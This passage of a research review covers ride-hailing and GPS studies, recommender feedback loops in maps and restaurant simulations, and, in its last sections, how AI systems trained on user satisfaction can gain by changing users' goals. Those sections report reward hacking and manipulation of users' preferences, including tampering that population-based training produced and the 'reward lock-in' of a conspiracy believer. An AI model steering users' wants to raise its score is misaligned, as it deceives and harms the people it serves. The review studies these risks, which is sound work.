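Austin provides a partial check because Uber and Lyft actually left the city. *The impact of ride hailing on parking* describes a survey in which 41 per cent of people switched to a personal vehicle and only 3 per cent to public transport, while 9 per cent bought a car. Clewlow and Mishra point out that the respondents were not representative, and the survey covered Austin rather than Denver, so the low public transport figure doesn't prove that Henao's passengers were mistaken. But asking passengers about one ride would not show that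 some of them would buy a car.

This uncertainty also affects estimates of traffic. CU Denver's *Ride-hailing increases vehicle miles traveled* (2018) reports that ride-hailing led to 83 per cent more driving for the passengers in Henao's study. Henao could measure how far he drove, including the empty miles between rides, but the 83 per cent figure also depends on passengers' answers about how they would otherwise have travelled.

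The surveys are more useful for learning why people ride. In Clewlow and Mishra's survey, 38 per cent of users regularly took ride-hailing to bars and parties, more than for any other kind of outing. Among users with cars, 33 per cent said they used it to avoid driving after drinking. These answers fit the increases in drinking that Teltser and colleagues found, and suggest that riders already disliked having to drive after drinking and used ride-hailing to avoid it.

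### Does GPS weaken navigation skill?

Satellite navigation (GPS) might also affect how well people find their way without it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal. In one task, participants explored a virtual maze with twelve paths leading out from the centre and landmarks such as mountains and pyramids in the distance. They saw the paths two at a time and learned which one in each pair contained an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently. Participants could still find the objects if they had learned where the paths lay among the landmarks, but not if they had memorised turns such as "go left when I see the pyramids".

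Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on their first attempt with the new pairs. They also drew poorer maps of a second maze and noticed fewer landmarks there. The correlations were between −0.22 and −0.26, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. At −0.22, GPS use accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

Thirteen of the drivers returned about three years later. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined more on some of the tests. On the second attempt with the new pairs, the correlation was −0.68, but with so few people the plausible range was −0.91 to −0.10. The first attempt showed no sign of a decline.

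People who are bad at finding their way have more reason to use GPS, so poor navigation could lead to heavy GPS use rather than result from it. Dahmani and Bohbot tried to rule this out by asking drivers to rate their own sense of direction. They found no relation between the ratings and lifetime hours of GPS use, and concluded that heavy users had not turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction.

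That conclusion assumes people can judge their own sense of direction, and the drivers in this study mostly couldn't. Their ratings of themselves were unrelated to how they performed in the second maze, and drivers with higher ratings did worse on part of the first. A driver could keep getting lost, use GPS more as a result, and still claim a good sense of direction. In the follow-up, the plausible range for the correlation between GPS use and changes in the ratings ran from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data are consistent with almost any relationship between the two.

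Larger studies disagree with each other. In two studies with 249 participants, Topete and colleagues found that people who depended more on GPS were worse at navigating. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 817 people who studied a map and then steered a boat in a mobile game. It found no detectable link between reliance on GPS and how directly people reached their goals, although the sample was large enough to detect a small one. The game mainly tests whether people can follow a map they have just seen, so it might miss a weakness in learning new surroundings.

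Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, studied 895 drivers with an average age of 71. Those who used GPS more often rated their own sense of direction lower but did no worse on the study's tests. The simplest explanation is that drivers who doubt themselves turn to GPS. GPS users also drove further, about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users. GPS may have given them the confidence to go to more places, or people who drive a lot may have more use for it.

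*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024), the newest meta-analysis, reviewed 23 studies of 13 to 636 participants each and pooled the results of 18. GPS use had a correlation of −0.18 with knowledge of an environment and −0.25 with self-rated sense of direction. Its correlation with wayfinding, meaning planning and following a route, was 0.07 and could have been due to chance. Most of the wayfinding experiments tested people while they were using GPS, so they provide little evidence about how people find their way without it.

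All five studies that only observed people's GPS use found that heavier users knew less about their environment. Results were mixed in the six experiments that gave some people GPS and others a map, a compass or no aid. The GPS group learned less in two experiments, did better on at least one measure in two, and did no differently in the other two. If GPS use fully explained the link in the observational studies, the experiments should agree with them more than they do. Part of the link is therefore probably reverse causation, in which people who know their environment less well use GPS more.

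Most of these experiments also lasted only as long as a lesson or a walk, whereas the worry is about years of use. One tested people before and after three months of using GPS and found no effect, but Miola and colleagues rated it at high risk of bias. A better test would randomly assign regular GPS users to go without it for several months and see whether their navigation improved. It is plausible that habitual GPS use weakens some navigation skills a little, but nobody has shown that it does.

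### When the unaided trip becomes harder

If people lose this skill, the app can change their choices without changing their tastes. Suppose a restaurant's benefit to a diner is 9, and she subtracts 3 for the trouble of finding her own way there. The restaurant scores 6 and beats the cafe's 5. An app then reduces the trouble to 2, so the restaurant scores 7. After years of following directions, she has forgotten the way, and she would now subtract 4.5 for the trip without the app. If her phone breaks, the restaurant scores only 4.5 and she eats at the cafe.

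She still rates the restaurant at 9, but a researcher who compared her choices before she had the app with those after she lost it might conclude that she had stopped liking it. To check, the researcher could ask a friend to sit beside her and give directions. If that brings the effort of getting there back down to 2, she will go to the restaurant again, which she would not do if her taste had changed.

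In Stigler and Becker's terms, she has lost some of her consumption capital. The Cairo riders may have gained some, if they learned to plan their trips better. Using an app can therefore make it easier to do without it later if people learn from it, or harder if they stop practising.

The loss of skill also makes the app seem more valuable. At first the diner gained 1 point from it, because the restaurant scored 7 with the app and 6 without. Now she gains 2, because without the app her best option is the cafe at 5. She might pay more for the app or complain more loudly if it disappeared, even though its directions have not improved. The same could happen with AI assistants, and researchers have begun to look for such dependence on them.

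## Simulations of apps that learn from the trips they cause

Apps that recommend places and routes learn from where people go. People make some of those trips because the app recommended them, so the app can count the effect of its own recommendations as evidence of what its users like.

A hypothetical town has two restaurants that diners like equally. By chance, 55 of last month's 100 diners went to the first restaurant and 45 went to the second. An app trained on those visits recommends the first. Half of the next 100 diners follow the recommendation and the other half split evenly, so the first restaurant gets 75 diners and the second gets 25. When the developers retrain the app on the new visits, it estimates that people prefer the first restaurant by three to one, even though they still like both equally.

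In this feedback loop, a recommender influences behaviour, then learns from that behaviour as if it were independent evidence of taste. If half of diners keep following the recommendation, the split stays at 75 to 25, and more data only increases the app's confidence that diners prefer the first restaurant. Its predictions also seem to improve, because a guess that the next diner will choose the first restaurant is now right 75 per cent of the time, up from 55. If the second restaurant had happened to lead in the first month, the app would now have equal confidence that diners prefer the second.

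The size of the error depends on obedience. If a fraction *a* of diners follow the recommendation, the first restaurant's share is

share = *a* + (1 − *a*) / 2

That comes to 100 per cent if every diner obeys and 55 per cent if only one in ten does. Even 55 per cent is just enough to make the original accident permanent.

The app's records don't show which of the 75 diners followed its advice and which would have gone to the first restaurant anyway. The developers could find out how many followed it by choosing the recommendation at random. Of 100 diners who see the first restaurant recommended, 75 would go there, and of another 100 who see the second recommended, 25 would go to the first. Each restaurant would get 100 of the 200 diners, so people like them equally, and the difference between 75 and 25 measures the app's influence.

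### How Google Maps learns which routes people like

Drivers don't always want the fastest route, because they also care about things like hills, safety and the state of the road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes how Google learned these preferences from past trips. Inverse reinforcement learning uses what people did to infer what they wanted.

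The model gives every stretch of road a score and picks the route with the highest total. During training, it compares how often drivers used each stretch with how often it expected them to. It raises the score of a road that drivers used more than expected and lowers the score of one they used less. In a classic version of the method, which Barnes and colleagues built on, the scores of two routes, A and B, end up differing by

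score of A − score of B = ln(*drivers on A* / *drivers on B*)

If drivers split evenly, the difference is zero. If they like both routes equally but half follow an app that recommends A, they split 75 to 25, and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, all of which the method counts as driver preference.

Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to train their models and another 10 million to test them. All the trips came from people using the app's active navigation mode, so a recommended route was on the screen as they drove. The researchers judged each model by how often its route exactly matched the one the driver took. For cars, the match rate was 38.9 per cent for a model that always picked the fastest route, 42.8 per cent for one with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads, and 49.6 per cent for the new model.

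A driver who follows the app's route may like the route, trust the app or not be thinking about it. The training method treats all three as a preference for the route. The test can't reveal this error because the test trips also came from people using navigation.

Barnes and colleagues do not discuss whether drivers were following the app's own suggestion. They admit that the model will learn some scores that do not reflect "users' true latent preferences", but they attribute this to poor-quality trips in the data. They removed trips that contained loops, had a weak GPS signal or were unusually long.

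It is hard to tell how much this matters. The match rates may be low because drivers often ignored the app, but also because a single different turn counts as a mismatch and the average car trip covered about 100 stretches of road. The models also used typical travel times, so their routes could differ from those the app recommended on the day.

Some trips are good evidence of what drivers want. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private property because it had a large gate. Google Maps sent drivers on a longer detour, but the gate was almost never closed, and many drivers used the road anyway. The paper's new model learned from these drivers to recommend the road. A driver who overrules the app reveals more about what she wants than one who follows it, so a system that learns preferences should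 give her trip more weight.

Barnes also mentions that Google tested the model in live experiments comparing two versions of the app. If drivers saw different routes at random, those experiments could separate drivers' taste from their obedience to the app, in the same way as the restaurant test. Barnes does not report how closely drivers followed each version.

### Three years of restaurant recommendations

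Only the companies that run these apps can see both what an app recommended and where people went next, as Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo point out in *The urban impact of AI* (2026). Researchers outside those companies have to simulate how recommendations and trips affect each other.

The most realistic simulation so far is by Weng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They used six months of phone location records from 4,000 residents in each of Boston, San Francisco and Detroit, and 8,000 in Chicago. Each simulated resident kept the dates and lengths of their real trips, and the simulation changed only where they ate. It repeated each person's schedule to cover about three years.

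Before each meal, the app lists up to 20 places within a realistic distance of the resident's last stop. It leaves out places that are full, meaning they have already had one and a half times their usual visits that week. The resident picks from the list, favouring places with higher scores. Every week the app retrains on the last four months of visits, including the ones it caused.

Weng and colleagues compared four ways of ranking restaurants. They ran each one again with an app that was trained once and never updated, to isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

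| How the app ranks restaurants (Boston) | Accuracy | Income segregation | No visits, weekly retraining | No visits, trained once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own most-visited places | 0.322 | 0.353 | 46% | 15% |
| Places similar to those the person visits | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21% | 5% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 62% | 19% |
| Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47% | 12% |
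| Random choice among places in reach | – | 0.163 | 3% | – |
| Residents' real visits | – | 0.291 | – | – |

*Accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the place a person really visited is nearer the top of the list. "No visits" is the share of restaurants that no simulated resident visited in the previous three months.*

Across the four areas, between 21 and 71 per cent of restaurants lost all their simulated visitors. Retraining caused 55 to 75 per cent of that loss. A restaurant that nobody visits for four months drops out of the training data, and the app stops recommending it.

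The same thing can happen to one person's list. Suppose the diner usually eats at the cafe but goes to a noodle bar a few times a year. If four months pass without a visit, an app that ranks only her own recent places drops the noodle bar. She likes it as much as ever, but in the simulation she never goes back, because she eats only where the app suggests.

Real diners walk past restaurants and hear about them from friends, so the simulation probably exaggerates how many places would lose their customers. Fewer restaurants went unvisited when Weng and colleagues had the simulated Boston residents use the app for 25 to 75 per cent of their choices and choose as they had in real life for the rest. A restaurant with no simulated visitors wouldn't necessarily close, because the simulated residents are a small sample of the people who eat out. But the small sample isn't the main reason restaurants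 went unvisited, since only 3 per cent had no visits when residents chose at random.

### Accuracy and income segregation

Weng and colleagues also measured how much people of different incomes ate in the same places. They divided residents into four equal groups by the typical income of their home neighbourhood and calculated

segregation = ⅔ × (|*p*₁ − ¼| + |*p*₂ − ¼| + |*p*₃ − ¼| + |*p*₄ − ¼|)

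where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the shares of a person's exposure that come from each income group. The result is 0 for someone who meets all four groups equally and 1 for someone who meets only one. A person whose exposure is 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent scores 0.27, close to the real Boston average of 0.29.

In all four areas, the most accurate ranking recommended people's own most-visited places. It also left them 15 to 21 per cent more segregated than they really were. Recommending those places predicts past visits well because people tend to go back to them. But people also try other places now and then, and an app that offers only old favourites takes away that variety. About three-quarters of the extra segregation came from retraining.

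The poorest group was already the most segregated, and in Boston its score rose from 0.360 to 0.413. Restaurants in quieter and poorer neighbourhoods were also more likely to lose all their simulated visitors.

More accurate rankings consistently led to more segregation, but four methods are too few to establish a general rule, and one of them was barely accurate. Recommending what similar people like brought income groups together, but partly by sending everyone to the same restaurants, and it left the most restaurants without visits. Recommending places similar to those a person already visits looks like the best compromise. It reduced accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent, kept segregation close to its real level and left the fewest restaurants without visits.

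### Giving less popular places a boost

Weng and colleagues tested a simple remedy that an app could add to its existing ranking. It gives each restaurant a bonus for being less popular:

new score = (1 − λ) × *original score* + λ × *bonus*

The bonus depends on 1 / log(2 + *n*), where *n* is the number of residents who visited in the last four months. The original score and the bonus both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a popular restaurant has an original score of 1 and no bonus, while a quiet one has a score of 0.6 and the full bonus. With λ at 0.2, the popular restaurant leads 0.80 to 0.68. With λ at 0.35, the quiet one leads 0.74 to 0.65.

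The researchers then looked for the strongest boost that lowered an app's accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. In Boston, this cut the number of restaurants without visits by 54 to 75 per cent. For the app that recommends people's own favourites, the share of restaurants without visits fell from about 46 per cent to about 19, while accuracy fell by 11 per cent. Segregation under that app fell from 21 per cent above the real level to 13 per cent above it. The boost also reduced segregation under two of the other rankings, but raised it by about 1 per cent under the least accurate one.

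More mixing could mean sending people to places where they feel they don't belong. So Weng and colleagues measured how often residents ate where their own income group made up at least half of the other visitors. That share fell by 8 per cent under one ranking and rose under the other three.

A milder remedy matched each person's recommendations to how often they had visited less popular places. It had almost no effect, because most people had rarely visited such places and the app therefore rarely suggested them.

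The loss of accuracy may not make diners worse off. If the app in the two-restaurant town recommended each place half the time, diners would split evenly. A test based on the earlier month's visits, when 75 out of 100 diners chose the first restaurant, would count the change as a mistake even if nobody's dinner was worse. But a simulation that doesn't measure enjoyment can't rule out that some people would like the quieter restaurants less.

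### More variety for each person, less for the city

In an earlier simulation, Mauro and colleagues found that recommendations made individuals' visits more varied. They used visits that 1,083 people in New York had logged on the app Foursquare, and simulated about three months, retraining the recommender each week. They got similar results for Tokyo.

They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when visits are spread evenly and rises towards 1 as they concentrate on a few places. Under the algorithm with the strongest effect, the average person's coefficient fell from about 0.2 with no recommendations to 0.09 when everyone always followed them. The citywide coefficient meanwhile rose by 47 per cent to 0.7, as a few venues got far more of the visits.

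Each person's visits can become more varied while everyone's visits together become concentrated in fewer places. Suppose ten diners each eat eight times a month at their own local cafe and twice at their own local bakery. An app then sends all ten to the same five restaurants downtown, twice each. Each diner now visits five places instead of two, but the total number of places with customers falls from twenty to five. In the simulation, the most popular tenth of venues attracted 33 per cent of people's earlier connections to venues and 57 per cent of the new ones.

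Whether visits concentrate depends partly on which algorithm the designers choose. Recommending places similar to those a person already visits spread the city's visits slightly more evenly, and the same method left the fewest restaurants empty in Weng and colleagues' study.

The increase in personal variety is less certain, because Mauro and colleagues compared the app's users with a formula rather than with real people choosing for themselves. In the formula, the chance of trying somewhere new is 0.6 × *S*^−0.21, where *S* is the number of places the person has already visited. Someone who has been to 30 places therefore tries a new one about 29 per cent of the time. If real people explore more than that, the simulation overstates how much variety an app adds.

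Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, raise another doubt, using data on Amazon purchases and music listening. Like Mauro and colleagues, they found more personal variety in simulations where people followed recommendations more often. But when they held that rate constant and tracked variety over time, each person's variety fell under every algorithm. A listener who follows the app might start with 15 artists and end with 12, while one who ignores it ends with 8. Comparing only the final numbers suggests that the app increased variety, even though the first listener's range shrank.

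Barlacchi and colleagues call the increase illusory. That seems too strong, because the listener with the app still hears more artists than the one without it. They report that obedience mainly affected how much variety there was, rather than how it changed over time, so the app may not be the main cause of the decline. When people in the model choose for themselves, 40 per cent of the options they consider come from what they have bought or played most, which could narrow their choices even without an app.

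### Do navigation apps crowd drivers onto the same roads?

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They collected real route suggestions from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and ran simulations in which between zero and 100 per cent of drivers followed them.

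When everyone followed an app, the number of road segments that carried any traffic fell by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent in Rome. At low adoption, it rose by about 1 per cent at most. Drivers with similar journeys get similar advice. Using several competing apps made little difference because their suggestions largely overlap.

The traffic moved mostly onto motorways and other large roads, which doesn't fit Metz's argument that apps send drivers down minor roads. In Florence, traffic on large roads produced 18 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions when no drivers used apps and 36 per cent when all of them did.

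In heavy traffic, apps reduced emissions at first by helping some drivers avoid slow routes, but the recommended roads filled up as more drivers followed the apps' recommendations. In Florence, the savings were greatest when 70 to 80 per cent of drivers used an app, and shrank beyond that. In Rome, they peaked at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the app. When every driver there used an app, four of the six services increased emissions compared with using no app, including Bing Maps by 9.1 per cent and Google Maps by 2.2 per cent. In Milan, some services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when everyone used them. TomTom's environmentally friendly routes followed much the same pattern, because a road that saves fuel for one driver may not do so for thousands. Google Research acknowledges that navigation products route each vehicle individually and do not yet optimise traffic across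 the whole network.

These results depend on how people drive without an app. Cornacchia and colleagues assumed that such drivers look for the fastest route but misjudge the time each road takes by a random factor between one and five. Drivers who make large mistakes spread over more of the road network, which makes the app's users look more concentrated by comparison. The pattern still held when the researchers made the mistakes smaller or larger.

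The simulated apps also did not learn from the traffic they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues think a feedback loop would make the concentration worse, but it could also reduce it. More visits make a restaurant look more popular, so an app recommends it more, whereas more cars make a road slower, so an app with live traffic data recommends it less. If two roads each take 20 minutes and the app sends everyone down one of them until it takes 30, the app will start recommending the other. An app that also learns which roads drivers like from the trips they make would tend to recommend busy roads more, and nobody has yet simulated the two effects together.

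### Obedience and fixed tastes

Each of these models needs a figure for how often people follow the app's suggestions. In Weng and colleagues' main simulation, people follow them for every meal. Mauro and colleagues tried rates from zero to 100 per cent but gave everyone the same rate. Cornacchia and colleagues divided drivers into those who always follow the app and those who never do. None of them measured how often real people follow such advice.

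In real life, obedience to suggestions varies widely. Most app users in the Atlanta survey said they followed the suggested route on at least 80 per cent of trips, whereas almost none of the airport employees responded to letters about carpooling. The true figure for restaurants is unknown. Mauro and colleagues therefore call their work a "what-if" analysis, and the results are best read as what could happen at a given level of obedience.

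The researchers also decide in advance how the simulated people choose. In Mauro and colleagues' simulation, people who ignore the app are more likely to return to places they have visited often, so a visit that the app caused could lead to further visits without it. This rule applies whether or not the person enjoyed the visit, so it only loosely resembles an acquired taste. Barlacchi and colleagues chose the formula that makes a product's appeal depend on its popularity. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, warn that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and are poor at revealing unexpected outcomes. For example, a simulation can't show a change of taste unless the researchers build it in.

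The simulations therefore show how an app can distort what people do and what it infers about them, but they are not evidence that it changes what people want. In the two-restaurant town, diners split evenly again the evening after the developers switch the app off.

The result would be different if a year of recommendations made people fonder of the first restaurant. Suppose half of diners still follow the app, but 70 per cent of the others now choose the first restaurant. Its share rises to 85 per cent, and the app's initially mistaken estimate that people prefer it is now correct. The share would also be 85 per cent if tastes had stayed the same and the proportion of diners following the app had risen from 50 to 70 per cent. An app that learns only from visits can't distinguish the two cases, and if it is designed only to predict the next visit, it doesn't need to.

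## Why a system rewarded for satisfaction may change its user's goals

Recommendation apps mostly predict what people will choose. Developers can also train an AI system to satisfy people, for example by rewarding replies that users rate highly. A system trained this way can raise its score by getting better at giving people what they want, or by leading them to want something that is easier to provide.

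The argument has four premises. Developers train the system to increase users' satisfaction. The system's behaviour can affect what users want. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, whether or not the developers intended it. Together, these conditions create an influence incentive, a feature of a system's objective that lets it score higher by changing the user. The likely result is goal substitution, in which the service leads a person to replace their original goal with an easier one.

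A system rewarded for satisfaction can learn to change its users' goals without planning to, and without anyone intending it. Suppose an assistant gives slightly different advice to thousands of aspiring writers, and those it steers towards modest projects give it higher ratings. Training then makes that kind of advice more common. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) calls one version of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape people's preferences in ways that raise its short-term reward at the expense of their well-being. The paper argues that this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because the effect is then hard to identify. The user's requests won't necessarily reveal it either, because each new prompt may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About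 Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out.

### The novel and the short story

A woman wants to write a novel and asks an AI assistant for help. A good novel would be worth 9 to her, but she has only a 30 per cent chance of finishing one, so its expected value is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7. She has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a good short story, but that would be worth only 2 to her, for an expected value of 1.8, so she prefers to try the novel.

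The assistant praises her shorter pieces and suggests an idea for a story whenever she gets stuck. After some months she prefers writing stories and values a good one at 6. Writing one now has an expected value to her of 5.4, twice what the novel offered, so an assistant rewarded for her satisfaction earns more by changing her goal. By her original values, she has given up an expected value of 2.7 for one of 1.8.

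| Chance of finishing the novel | Novel, by her original values | Story, by her original values | Story, after her values change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| 70% | 6.3 | 1.8 | 5.4 |

If her chance of finishing the novel is only 10 per cent, the story is better even by her original values. An honest adviser would tell her the odds, and she might sensibly choose the story. If the chance is between 20 and 60 per cent, the novel is better by her original values, but the assistant would score higher if she came to prefer stories.

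Even when aiming lower is good advice, the score also rewards the assistant for changing her values. If she writes the story but still values it at 2, her expected satisfaction is 1.8, compared with 5.4 if the assistant also changes her values. To get the same score by helping her with the novel, the assistant would have to double her chance of finishing it, from 30 per cent to 60. Whether training produces better help or a change of goal may depend on which is easier to achieve.

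The change isn't necessarily bad for her. She may have discovered that she enjoys finishing things, which would make the 6 a better-informed judgement than the 2. But the satisfaction score would be the same if the assistant had flattered her into changing her judgement.

### The same incentive in recommenders

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument about social media in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An algorithm that maximises clicks can show people what they like, but it can also make them more predictable. Russell argued that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm gains by making views more extreme. He presented this as already happening, which is harder to establish than the incentive, because someone who discovers a new video channel may watch more of it without any change in taste.

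*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that a different training method can bring out a system's incentive to change what it is predicting, even when the scoring stays the same. In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest average error in the current round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Suppose each number normally adds 1 to the average squared error, so that predicting zero for both gives an error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 and removes 1 in the next round, which lowers the error to about 1.25 per round.

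An ordinary learning algorithm did not exploit this, because it adjusted each prediction without regard to later rounds. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Programs that happened to tamper with the numbers made smaller errors and were kept, so this method often produced tampering. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between an incentive that is present, one that a training method can find, and one that a system acts on. The same method made users' interests drift faster and further in a simulated news recommender, although the researchers had designed the simulation so that interests could drift.

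According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a recommender can gain by changing users' opinions only if its recommendations affect what users think and what users then think affects its score. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the first condition as an ability and the second as a motive. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses a causal diagram to test formally for the incentive to change opinions. To remove the motive, it suggests scoring the recommender on the clicks that designers would predict from a user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not raise its score.

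A route planner scored only on travel time to a fixed destination can't improve its score by changing where the driver wants to go. Suppose a driver enters the address of a restaurant 30 minutes away. Finding a 25-minute route improves the score by five minutes, but persuading the driver to prefer a cafe five minutes away doesn't improve it, because the score still depends on the travel time to the restaurant.

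The company could give the planner an incentive to change people's destinations by scoring it on the average length of every trip or on star ratings after arrival, since sending people to nearer places could raise either score. Fixing the destination in the objective protects against this, but an assistant trained on general satisfaction has no equivalent constraint.

A system can change its users' preferences even without an incentive to do so. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive reduced the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same topics. *Discovering Agents* (2022) adds that scoring a system against a model of the user may not remove the incentive at all, depending on how the designers obtained the model.

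*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that try to maximise engagement over a long period. Some tastes are easier to serve, because more content exists for them or because users with strong preferences engage more than those with weak ones, so a recommender may gain by shifting users towards those tastes. Ordinary engagement measures don't count this change as good or bad. A recommender that completely replaced someone's preferences would therefore look successful as long as the person stayed engaged.

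The researchers proposed estimating these shifts before releasing a recommender, and comparing them with how preferences would have changed under random recommendations. The size of a shift is

shift = *value of the chosen items by the new preferences* − *their value by the natural preferences*

For the writer, this is 5.4 − 1.8 = 3.6 if she would otherwise have kept her original values, and zero if she would have come to prefer short stories without the assistant. In the researchers' simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35 per cent worse on their measure than one that considered only the next choice. The next-choice recommender did 40 per cent worse than one with a penalty for shifting preferences. The simulated users followed a theory of preference change from earlier work, and the paper notes that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders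 have.

### A model of people whose wants change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to AI systems in general. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order her fast food. The assistant can't satisfy both requests, and the usual models of AI training provide no way to decide which one should count, because they assume that a person's preferences never change.

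Their model has five parts: the possible situations *S*, the person's possible states of mind Θ, the assistant's actions *A*, a rule *T* for how situations and states of mind change after each action, and a reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> for each state of mind θ. Each *R*<sub>θ</sub> gives how the person in state of mind θ would rate any action, including actions taken when they are in a different state of mind. States of mind include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, so the model also covers changes that are not strictly changes in preference.

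To score a whole course of action, designers have to decide which state of mind rates each step. Three of the options, for *H* steps, are

real-time score = *R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + *R*<sub>θ₁</sub>(step 1) + …

initial score = *R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 0) + *R*<sub>θ₀</sub>(step 1) + …

final score = *R*<sub>θ_H</sub>(step 0) + *R*<sub>θ_H</sub>(step 1) + …

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the real-time score with Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. He rates each step at 10 if the assistant leaves him alone and −100 if it shows him conspiracy material. Seeing the material turns him into a believer, who rates further material at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over two steps, leaving Bob alone scores 20 and showing him the material scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 30 and showing him the material scores 100, so the best-scoring assistant makes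 him a conspiracy theorist.

Formally, an objective creates an influence incentive if every course of action that scores best on it makes the person's states of mind develop differently than they would have if the assistant had done nothing. This covers side effects as well as deliberate strategies, so again no intention is necessary.

Bob's greater satisfaction afterwards is not enough to justify the real-time score. The score can favor influencing a person even if they would rather the assistant did nothing, both before and after being influenced. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person in an ordinary state of mind rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, the person rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Three steps of inaction score 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The total rises only because the influenced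 person rates both options more highly.

With the initial score, the assistant can't gain by changing the preferences Bob rates it with. But if Bob is already a believer when training starts, the best-scoring assistant keeps him one, and pushes him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again later might not help, because by then he would ask to stay as he is.

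The initial score can also lead an assistant to change its user. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He does, and he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the score counts only his original ambition.

The ratings in Bob's case also fit Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings can't treat the two cases differently, because the ratings are identical.

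### Eight answers to whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to this question, and the advice for the writer depends on which is used. Suppose she takes on two projects, with a 30 per cent chance of finishing each novel, and her values change while she works on the first story. If she rates each project as she goes along, two stories score 1.8 + 5.4 = 7.2 and two novels score 2.7 + 2.7 = 5.4.

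| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Main drawback | Best for the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changes that pay off later | Stories |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections | Stories |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, and possibly later misery | Novels |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop in better ways | Novels |
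| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing | Novels |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses later harm and makes the AI less capable | Novels |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designers choose | The designers must know which is right | Depends on their choice |
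| Unambiguous desirability | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction | Novels |

*Assumes that without the assistant she would have gone on wanting to write novels.*

Unambiguous desirability is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a course of action only if the user, in every state of mind, would rate it at least as highly as having no assistant. From the courses that pass, it picks one that cannot be changed to raise her rating in one state of mind without lowering it in another. The writer, in her original state of mind, objects to the stories, so the assistant may not steer her towards them. If her chance of finishing a novel were 10 per cent, she would rate the stories higher even in her original state of mind, and the switch would pass. But if her ratings covered only the finished work, the rule would permit flattery as readily as honest advice.

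Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious, and that there may be no neat solution. They are still fairly hopeful, because people help friends whose wants are changing even though they have no theory of how to do it.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that developers should regulate how an AI shapes people's preferences, so that any changes are based on good information and are ones people would endorse on reflection. That would help to separate honest advice about the novel from flattery, but someone must still decide what counts as reflection. The standard would also be hard to apply in practice because, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out, people's choices reveal little about how or why their moral preferences changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends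 the question from one user to a whole population.

### How far ahead the training looks

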